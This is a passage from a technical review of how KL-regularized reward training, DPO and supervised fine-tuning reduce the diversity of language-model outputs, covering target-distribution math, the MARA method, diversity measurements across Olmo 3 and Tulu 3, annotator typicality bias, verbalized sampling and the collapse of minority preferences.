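where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers y. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(x) + r(x)/β = log p*(x) + log Z, and substituting this into the bracket gives

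J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

β log Z does not depend on q, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the model to p*. A model that can represent any distribution does best by matching p* exactly.

Two reverse KLs appear in this derivation. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models after pretraining, warns against confusing them. The penalty limits KL(q‖π_ref), which measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. The training as a whole minimizes KL(q‖p*), which measures how far the model is from the target.

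Korbak and colleagues read p* as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence. The prior is the reference model, the evidence is exp(r(x)/β), and the posterior is p*. In this view, the human text behind the reference model provides a first guess about what the model should write, and the reward scores correct it. If a company wants a chatbot that never curses, the evidence is 0 for texts with curses and 1 for all others. The posterior then gives texts with curses zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same.

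Their reading also separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. A developer can fail by choosing a target that misrepresents what people want, or by approximating a good target badly. Calling reward training mode-seeking can confuse these two choices, because a model with little variety may have matched a narrow target or approximated a broad one badly. Developers can also choose the method independently of the target. Korbak and colleagues mention a technique that approximates such a target using forward KL, with results comparable to those of penalized reward training.

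### How β weighs reward against frequency

Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them. What is left is the central equation of this subject:

log [p*(X)/p*(Y)] = log [π_ref(X)/π_ref(Y)] + [r(X) − r(Y)]/β.

The first term on the right is how much more often the reference model gives X than Y. The second is how much higher X scores than Y, divided by the penalty strength.

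Suppose that X is ten times as common as Y in the reference model, but Y scores 0.5 higher, which under Bradley-Terry means that 62% of judges prefer it. The first term is ln 10, or 2.30. At β = 1, the second term is −0.5, so the sum is 1.80 and X is about 6 times as likely as Y. At β ≈ 0.22, the terms cancel and the two answers are equally likely. At β = 0.1, the second term is −5, and Y is about 15 times as likely as X. So even with the same human data and judges, β determines how much reward it takes to outweigh frequency.

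If the scores reproduce the judges' choices, the target odds of X against Y are the judges' odds, raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds. At β = 1, writers and judges count equally, so if the reference model gives two answers equally often and 60% of judges prefer one, the target gives that one 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the judges' odds of 3 to 2 are raised to the tenth power, which makes the target odds about 58 to 1.

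On the Bayesian reading, setting β to 0.1 amounts to counting every judgment ten times, as if ten independent panels had all returned the same result. Bayes' rule does not justify this unless the developer has some reason to think the scores understate the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

### Collapse can be the correct solution

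*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper that fitted a bell curve and a flexible model to two humps, uses this equation to explain why reward training reduces variety. It argues that the usual settings often define a target with a single peak. A perfect algorithm with unlimited computing power would then produce a model with little variety, and that would be the correct result by the developer's own standard.

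This happens most easily when scores differ slightly and β is small. Take two answers that are equally common in the reference model and differ in score by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring answer is more than 10^43 times as probable in the target. At β = 0.05, which Lambert gives as the current setting in one open training library, it is about 7 times as probable.

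GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equation on a model with 100 possible outputs and two regions of high reward. One region scored 0.75 and the other scored 1, but the reference model produced the lower-scoring region about 6.7 times as often. The equation predicts a tie at β ≈ 0.132. In their simulation, the trained model favored the lower-scoring region at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't remove the problem, because the target still depends exponentially on the score.

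A checker gives all correct answers the same score, so the second term of the equation is zero. If X and Y are both correct and X is ten times as common as Y in the reference model, X is also ten times as common in the target. This ratio doesn't depend on β, so lowering the penalty doesn't make Y more likely relative to X.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse too, but "collapse" describes it less well. If the reference model splits 60–40 between two correct answers, the target does too, so no variety among them is lost. The target is narrow only if the reference model already was. In learning from human text, then, a correct answer survives however rare it is, but how often it appears depends entirely on its frequency.

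### Reversing the penalty

Since the usual penalty is a reverse KL, replacing it with a forward KL looks like the obvious way to make reward training mode-covering. The objective becomes Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(π_ref‖q). GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

q(x) = β π_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, set so that the probabilities add up to one. This target can have one peak or several, just like p*. It also leaves the ratio of two equally good answers as it was. And except in trivial cases such as constant rewards, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The intuition that a forward KL covers everything therefore can't simply carry over.

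The direction of the penalty still makes a difference. Suppose that X and Y from the earlier example are the only possible answers. At β = 0.1, Y leads by 4.6 to 1 under the forward penalty and 15 to 1 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, the leads are 54 to 1 and about 5 × 10^20 to 1. As β shrinks, the probability of the lower-scoring answer falls exponentially under the reverse penalty but only roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, because the forward penalty becomes infinite if that probability reaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the scores and the reference model. Those factors do determine which answer ends up well ahead at small β, but the direction of the penalty greatly affects how much probability the other answer keeps.

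To follow a true forward-KL gradient, a developer would have to fine-tune the model on samples from p*. Nobody can draw those samples directly, but some methods come close by generating many answers and fine-tuning on the ones that score well. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this as approximately minimizing the forward KL to a target shaped by reward. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore be a mode-covering way to aim at what people approve of.

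### A target that treats all good answers alike

Since the target follows from the scores, GX-Chen and colleagues change the scores. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch of sampled answers, it takes the good answer that is most common in the reference model as an anchor z. Every good answer y then receives the new score

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

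Answers below the threshold keep their original scores. The bonus for rarity cancels the first term of the central equation, so every good answer has the same probability in the target. If X is the anchor and Y is a tenth as common, Y's bonus is 0.23 when β = 0.1.

In their simplest test, they asked a three-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which it had already favored before this training. In many of the runs with MARA, it gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

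They then trained a smaller model on open-ended requests, with a reward model providing the scores. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| | Score from the reward model used in training | Score from a different reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
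| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The scores from the second reward model suggest that MARA's gain in variety did not come with worse answers. The evidence for that gain is weaker. The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version can't be distinguished from the standard methods, and the forward-KL version is ahead by a little under two standard errors. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, stayed below its starting value in every case.

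In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the established REINVENT method on both tasks and at both quality thresholds. On one task, MARA found 1,796 at the stricter threshold and REINVENT found 1,614, although individual runs varied by hundreds. But MARA did not consistently find more kinds of molecule. At the looser threshold on the same task, it found 59 broadly different structures, compared with REINVENT's 67.

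MARA also involves a value judgment, since it discards both the human frequencies and the score differences among answers above the threshold. It treats each string of text equally, so the problem with synonyms recurs, and an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings would get a hundred times the probability of an idea with ten. The choice between 1 and 2 avoids this problem because each number has only one correct form.

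### Why common answers pull ahead during training

The target alone cannot explain the results of the experiment with 1 and 2. Both numbers have the same reward, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them, and every run that starts from the same model has the same target. Yet nearly all the standard runs settled on one number, and not always the same one. If the target alone determined the outcome, runs with different random seeds should end in the same place, so the outcome must also depend on the path training takes.

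Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a model with a free probability for every answer, trained on the expected score alone. The log ratio of answers i and j then changes at the rate

q(i) a(i) − q(j) a(j),

where a is an answer's score minus the model's current average score. If two answers are equally good, the one that the model gives more often receives the larger push. The algorithm samples it more often and reinforces it each time, which makes it more common still.

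Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. Solving the equations for this case shows how the gap between the two correct answers grows during training. When the wrong answer has fallen to 5.5%, the correct ones are at 69% and 26%. When it has fallen to 0.2%, they are at 90% and 10%. Deleting the wrong answer would have left them at 60% and 40%.

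Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties and that collapse is unavoidable. This is too strong, because their theorem covers only the expected score. With a penalty, the optimum for these two answers is again in the ratio 60–40, so the penalty counteracts the drift, though with a very small β its effect may be too weak to matter before training ends. They propose dividing an answer's reward by how often the model currently gives it, which makes the final proportions match the rewards. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one, while the corrected version found all four.

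### Why the same bias makes learning fast

Tajwar and colleagues find that this preference for common answers can be an advantage. They compare the two directions of the KL for a model that can match its target exactly. As in the five-point survey, the forward KL pushes answer x in proportion to the gap p*(x) − q(x). The reverse KL pushes it in proportion to

q(x) [log(p*(x)/q(x)) + KL(q‖p*)].

Suppose the target gives two good answers 45% each and a bad one 10%, while the model currently gives them 20%, 2% and 78%. The forward KL pushes the rarer good answer harder (0.43) than the more common one (0.25). The reverse KL pushes the more common one harder (0.44) than the rarer one (0.09). Tajwar and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, when two answers are equally probable in the target and both are too rare in the model, the reverse KL adds more to the one that is already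 more probable in the model. They also prove that when two answers are equally common in the model and the target favors one of them, the reverse KL separates them faster than the forward KL does.

A model can thus become good quickly by committing to some of the good answers before it has learned the rest. This advantage doesn't always hold, since in the example the forward KL pushes the bad answer down slightly more (−0.68 against −0.53). But if a user needs only one good answer, there is little reason to wait for the model to learn the others.

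Their experiments support this when the starting model rarely writes the best answers. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. DPO did much better when the reward was highest for the shortest answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, and about the same when it was highest for answers of about average length. Training on answers freshly sampled from the current model also helped when the best answers were initially rare.

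DPO does not always move probability to the answers that people preferred. With a small model and real instructions, Tajwar and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fall. The freed probability went to other answers that no judge had compared, which could be better or worse.

### Training with no penalty at all

Everything said about p* assumes that β is above zero, but many developers now set it to zero. Lambert traces the change. The first project to train language models on human feedback adjusted β automatically to keep drift from the reference model near a chosen value. Later developers mostly used a small fixed β, and then many who trained reasoning models with checkers dropped the penalty. The recipe for GLM-5, a large Chinese model, omits the penalty to speed up learning. The recipes for Kimi K2 through K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot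 AI, have no reference model. Lambert and his colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

Other measurements differ on how much the penalty matters. *AGPO* (2026) compares penalties of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 for a mathematics model. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the model solved 77.2% on the first try without a penalty and 76.3% with the largest one. It solved 96.6% at least once in 256 tries without a penalty, and 96.3% with the largest. Dropping the penalty therefore reduced neither first-try accuracy nor coverage, though the method learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely, and very long training still led to a decline. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries. Without a penalty, its entropy fell from about 0.40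 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps. A penalty of 0.005 for those steps and 0.001 for the next 40 slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving past the point where the unpenalized run stalled.

These recipes succeed with checkers and no KL penalty, so the penalty is not always necessary. This counts against a 2022 argument by Korbak and colleagues that the penalty must account for the success of reward training, because maximizing reward without it leads to degenerate text. Their argument remains plausible for reward models, whose errors a language model can exploit more easily than a checker's.

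As Lambert notes, without the penalty the objective is no longer a reverse KL to a target shaped by reward. Still, Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training on a model's own answers tends to reach solutions closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does, though this doesn't guarantee that the model stays close. Dymetman proves that the closest fully correct distribution to the starting model is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In the example with two correct answers, that distribution is the 60–40 split, and training on the expected score moved the model well past it.

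### What is left of the label

Reward training is mode-seeking with respect to its target distribution, not human text. In the earlier example, X was the peak of human text, but at β = 0.1 the target puts most of the probability on Y. A small β can make the target's peaks very sharp. An exact mode-covering fit to the same target would be equally sharp, so the direction of the KL does not cause the loss of diversity that comes from this sharpness.

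The direction matters when the model misses its target. A model can miss because training stops too early or because it lacks the capacity to match the target everywhere. Dymetman shows how limited capacity interacts with β, using a base model with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate keeps the correct answers in their original proportions but is right only 93% of the time. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Calculating the penalized reward shows that the second candidate scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. If these are the only models available, lowering β to improve accuracy will select the one with almost no variety. A model with enough capacity would instead approach the full set of correct answers.

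*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to the reverse KL itself, because it reinforces the first successful answer that training finds. The analyses by Sinha and by Tajwar and their colleagues support this as an account of how training proceeds. Reward training is still mode-seeking in that sense, since it tends to build up the good answers that a model already gives often and leave the rarer ones behind. What people wrote most often therefore keeps an influence on the model that doesn't come from the scores. A developer who wants to preserve several good answers has to choose scores and a β whose target contains them all, and then check that the trained model has reached that target.

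## How much diversity do models lose, and at which training step?

A developer checking whether a trained model still gives a range of good answers has to decide which answers count as different. A dispute about one of OpenAI's models showed that this is difficult.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with davinci, which had only been pretrained. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on a single next token. The replies from davinci varied widely. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. Other wordings sometimes changed which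 number was most likely, but that number still got between about 10% and 70% of the probability.

janus tried to undo the effect by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into word salad. Replacing words in the middle of a reply rarely helped either, because the text usually returned to the same ending.

In the post, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is reward training with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7, and janus later added a correction. This is likelihood training, so one of the best-known examples of mode collapse came from a mode-covering objective. If the top-rated samples resemble each other, a model that fits them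 accurately will produce a narrow range of outputs. Reward training may still have contributed indirectly, because the rated samples came from a mix of earlier models and OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the tests with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Over four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher next-token entropy than the fine-tuned model or the RLHF model. The post argues that this is unsurprising because the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which limits how far its entropy can fall. That argument is weak when β is so small that the target itself is close to a single answer.

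One commenter objected that the post had originally used davinci as the base model, although text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were built on code-davinci-002. The main finding held with the correct base model, but that model no longer clearly had the lowest entropy on any prompt. Another commenter found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than its predecessor in actual use, because it kept writing rhymed verse after explicit requests for poems without rhyme.

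The same commenter argued that next-token entropy can fail to reflect the sameness that readers notice. janus had passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up describing a wedding party. The text leading up to the wedding could still vary a great deal. If 200-token stories have an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, their total entropy is 100 nats, equivalent to an even choice among more than 10^43 stories, all of which could end in a wedding.

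### How researchers measure diversity

Later studies mostly compare whole answers. Researchers draw a set of answers to the same prompt, often 16, and score how much they differ. Four measures are common:

- Distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n words. The score counts how many different runs the answers contain, with a correction for length.
- Embedding distance. A network turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the score is the average distance between pairs.
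- Contradiction. A classifier judges whether statements from different answers contradict or imply each other. More contradictions give a higher score.
- The Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen answers with nothing in common score 16.

These measures can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares short stories that models wrote before and after post-training, which covers every training step after pretraining. In one case, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used more varied wording to write stories that were more alike, so judging by the n-gram score alone would suggest that diversity had more than tripled.

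*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward training change the two in different ways. This difference may partly explain why the 2022 dispute was so hard to settle.

### Reward training after fine-tuning on human summaries

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the steps separately for a seven-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries, then trained it against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons, with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries before reward training and 16 after. The summaries became much less diverse in wording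 and meaning, but the contradiction score hardly changed.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts with each other. The loss of diversity was much smaller here, but it suggests that the RLHF model wrote in a similar style across posts. When they instead drew 16 summaries of each post from the fine-tuned model, without further training, and picked the one with the highest reward, diversity across posts was about the same as without the selection, or higher. Something in the reinforcement learning itself, and not just the reward model, must therefore have made the summaries more alike.

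A stronger KL penalty (a larger β) lowered both the quality and the diversity of the summaries. The drop in quality was expected, but diversity should have increased, because a larger β normally moves the training target closer to the more varied fine-tuned model used as the reference. Training therefore probably did not reach its target.

For models that follow general instructions, initial tests showed no meaningful difference in diversity between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because the diversity measures work best on short texts, whereas answers to instructions are long and RLHF tends to make them longer. Another possible explanation is that a single model, text-davinci-003, wrote all the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, so there may have been little variety left for reward training to remove.

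### Repeated outlines and uniform populations

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for passages that recur across answers to the same prompt. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base models and from RLHF models. They restricted the base model's sampling more tightly than the RLHF model's, so that both produced a similar number of distinct n-grams. Even so, the most common 10-gram appeared in an average of 60% of the RLHF model's answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a 25-gram, which is about a sentence. The shared passages appeared in the same order, and the answers varied in the text between them.

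When the RLHF models continued their own text, the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, their predictions were slightly less confident than the base models' and also worse. This was true even on chat data similar to their training data, and further likelihood training on the same kind of text did not close the gap.

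Li and colleagues suggest that this narrowness helps models write coherent long answers. To write one, a model has to be able to predict roughly what it will write later, and a fixed outline makes that easier. If this hypothesis is right, any method that produces good long answers will reduce diversity somewhat. But the study compared base models with fully trained ones, so its results don't show which training step caused the loss of diversity.

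*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tests whether a model can stand in for a population. Measuring the total spread of answers is not enough, because a hundred people who are all unsure in the same way can produce as much spread as a hundred people with firm but different views. The paper therefore compares the variation within a person to the variation between people, which is larger among real people. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people, either by raising the model's temperature or by describing a person's age, job and hometown in the prompt, and asked each simulated person twice for the color that goes with each of 199 words.

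In a second test, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Researchers had estimated from human answers a 43% probability that people hold more than one concept of a given animal, and 69% for a politician. None of the ten models was as diverse as people in these tests. In five comparisons between a model trained on preferences and one without such training, the preference-trained model was generally less diverse. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI systems instead of people. The fifth pair compares a chat model with its base model, so it combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reward training.

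### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of the separate steps. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every step. Its Think line writes out its reasoning before answering, and its Instruct line answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the embedding distance between answers, averaged over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's.

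| | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such step | no such step | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity drops most sharply at supervised fine-tuning in the Think line and at DPO in the Instruct line. The developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which was already down to 38% of the base model's diversity, so the full sequence for Instruct is 100, 38, 62, 39 and 34. Although the table shows Instruct 38 points below the base model after fine-tuning, its second round of fine-tuning raised diversity, and DPO then lowered it by 23 points.

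The two rounds used the same objective on different data. The roughly 2.3 million Think examples contained reasoning written by just two other models. The Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Zucchet and Linderman's result on entropy also suggests that the data caused the loss of diversity. If a model at the end of likelihood training is at least as spread out as its examples, then a narrow model must have learned from narrow examples. Their result concerns next-token entropy rather than meaning, so applying it here is an inference, but the recovery from 38% to 62% supports it.

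The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity after reward training, but this may be because the training changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on these problems, but only 5% on average across all tasks. The large loss on the mathematics problems fits Sinha and colleagues' description of training that keeps reinforcing whichever correct solution is already most common.

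Some of the lost variety was mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on instructions with strict format rules, 83% did. When a model gives 16 nearly identical correct answers, a majority vote among them adds little. Voting raised Think's accuracy on the grade-school problems by 0.4 points and the base model's by 24.

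Think's diversity fell most on tasks about contested values (by 78%) and common misconceptions (by 79%). On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, majority voting made every model less accurate, because the models tended to agree on the misconception. The quality of stories rose sharply as their diversity fell. The effective number of different stories per prompt dropped from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both fully trained models, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

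The Think and Instruct lines differ in more than their data, and Karouzos and colleagues claim only that data and diversity vary together. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, applying several training methods to the same one-sided data. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favors the individual and one that favors the group, and trained separate copies of a model toward opposite sides. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the trained side dominant, including on topics left out of training. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data.

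The models also got worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly asked for it. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. A little extra training on just that matching skill restored much of the lost ability and left the default answer mostly unchanged. So a model's ability to give other answers can change while its usual answer stays mostly the same, and a diversity score based on plain prompts measures only the usual answer. The experiment shows that likelihood training doesn't preserve variety when the data contain only one side, but not which method would preserve more when the data contain both.

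### Annotators prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the problem lies with the people who compare answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share this tendency, they will favor typical text even when a less typical answer is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

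r(x) = r_true(x) + α log π_ref(x) + noise,

where r_true is the real quality of an answer, π_ref(x) is its probability under a base model, and α measures the bias.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, where zero would mean no bias toward more probable answers.

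Putting this reward into the target distribution gives

p*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x)/β).

Two equally good answers would keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model if not for the bias, which raises that ratio to the power 1 + α/β. If one answer is ten times as likely as another in the reference model, and α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the common answer becomes a hundred times as likely as the other. This happens because both the reference model and the annotators' approval favor the common answer. A reward model that reproduced the annotators' judgments perfectly would not help, because the bias is in the judgments.

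The measured α can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The measured α may also reflect more than bias. If two answers are equally correct but the more typical one is clearer or better organized, an annotator has a good reason to prefer it.

Their own measurements show that preferences are only part of the explanation. They had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems at different stages of its training. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. More than half of the original diversity was therefore lost during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. DPO then removed nearly half of what was left, and typicality bias may well be a reason.

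### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes along with their probabilities. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but answers a request for a distribution with a set of jokes that resembles the distribution from pretraining.

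Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to list states with probabilities, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus (KL divergence 0.12). So the model still retained the proportions it learned in pretraining after it was trained on preferences, even though its ordinary answers no longer followed them.

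In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompts. After DPO, Tulu 3 showed about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with ordinary prompts. The simplest version of the method lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, especially in smaller models. On factual questions with many right answers, nearly all answers were still correct.

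People who rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also saw a difference:

| | One answer at a time | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly the whole gain for jokes came from asking for several at once, while most of the gain for poems and stories came from asking for probabilities.

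Karouzos and colleagues conclude that a change at inference time cannot cure the collapse on its own. They tested stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no diversity. Their conclusion is too broad, because verbalized sampling restores much more diversity, although even this method did not bring Tulu 3 back to its base model's level. Dierking and colleagues' results also suggest that recovering diversity through prompts gets harder as one-sided training continues.

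### Similar answers from different models

Asking several models adds less variety than one might expect, because models from different developers often give similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found highly uniform outputs across many model families and sizes.

Loss of diversity is easy to measure in the names of fictional characters. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story that began "Without a goodbye," the three ordinary outputs they print all continued with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Elara and Elias were among the recurring names, though the most common names varied by model. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories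 had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected from an even choice among 14 names. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

Banning the most common names did not solve the problem, because the models settled on new favorites. A better method was to ask the models for several sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, and give less weight to names that had already appeared often. This reduced the rate to 0.4%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring pattern, a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model. That model learned its cliché from examples, as one would expect from likelihood training.

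Newer models also have trouble choosing at random. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 questions with equivalent options and told them to pick at random, repeating each question 50 times. Their randomness index is the entropy of the choices divided by its maximum. An even choice among four options scores 1, while picking one option 97% of the time and the others 1% each scores 0.12. On text questions in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT-5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. In Chinese, Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.18. The options were equivalent in both languages, so a model's score on such a test depends heavily on how the question is presented.

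### What the objective explains

The chat format itself also affects diversity. janus found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, but this worked much less well when the same code appeared inside a chat. Chat models normally receive each message in a fixed template that marks whose turn it is. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *The Price of Format* (2025) found that such templates reduce diversity. But a template can't be the original cause, because a model has to learn from its training examples what sort of answer usually follows one.

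Annotators' preference for familiar text can affect only the training steps that use their judgments, so it doesn't explain the diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning. It also doesn't directly explain why the models that Murthy and colleagues tested were less diverse after training on AI preferences, unless the AI judges have a similar bias.

Preference training reduces diversity when the model still has some to lose. DPO removed 37% of the remaining diversity in the Instruct line and 48% in Tulu 3, but only about a tenth in the Think line, which had already lost most of its diversity. These figures combine the effects of the reverse KL and the target, which GX-Chen and colleagues show can be narrow by design. Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of optimization, because picking the best of 16 summaries used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different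 posts more alike.

Models lost the most diversity, relative to the base model, during likelihood training. The first round of supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the diversity in Olmo 3 and 54% in Tulu 3. Likelihood training is mode-covering, so it has no tendency to drop parts of its data. The loss most likely occurred because the fine-tuning examples were much more uniform than the pretraining text. Many of them came from other chat models, which had lost variety in their own training. Replacing reward training with likelihood training would therefore not restore the range of human answers unless the examples also came from a wide range of people.

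## What happens to minority preferences and opinions?

Examples from a wide range of people will include minority views, but training on preferences can still remove them. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a case in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that reproduces these choices exactly scores the first answer higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04. If a developer maximizes the score alone, the trained model always gives the first answer, even though almost half the people prefer the second. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

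The usual KL penalty softens this result by an amount that depends on β and on the reference model. The log-ratio equation for the target distribution gives these shares for the majority's answer:

| Reference model's share for the majority's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the target reproduces the 51–49 split. Lowering β to 0.01 leaves the minority's answer with less than 2% of the probability, although the people and their preferences are the same.

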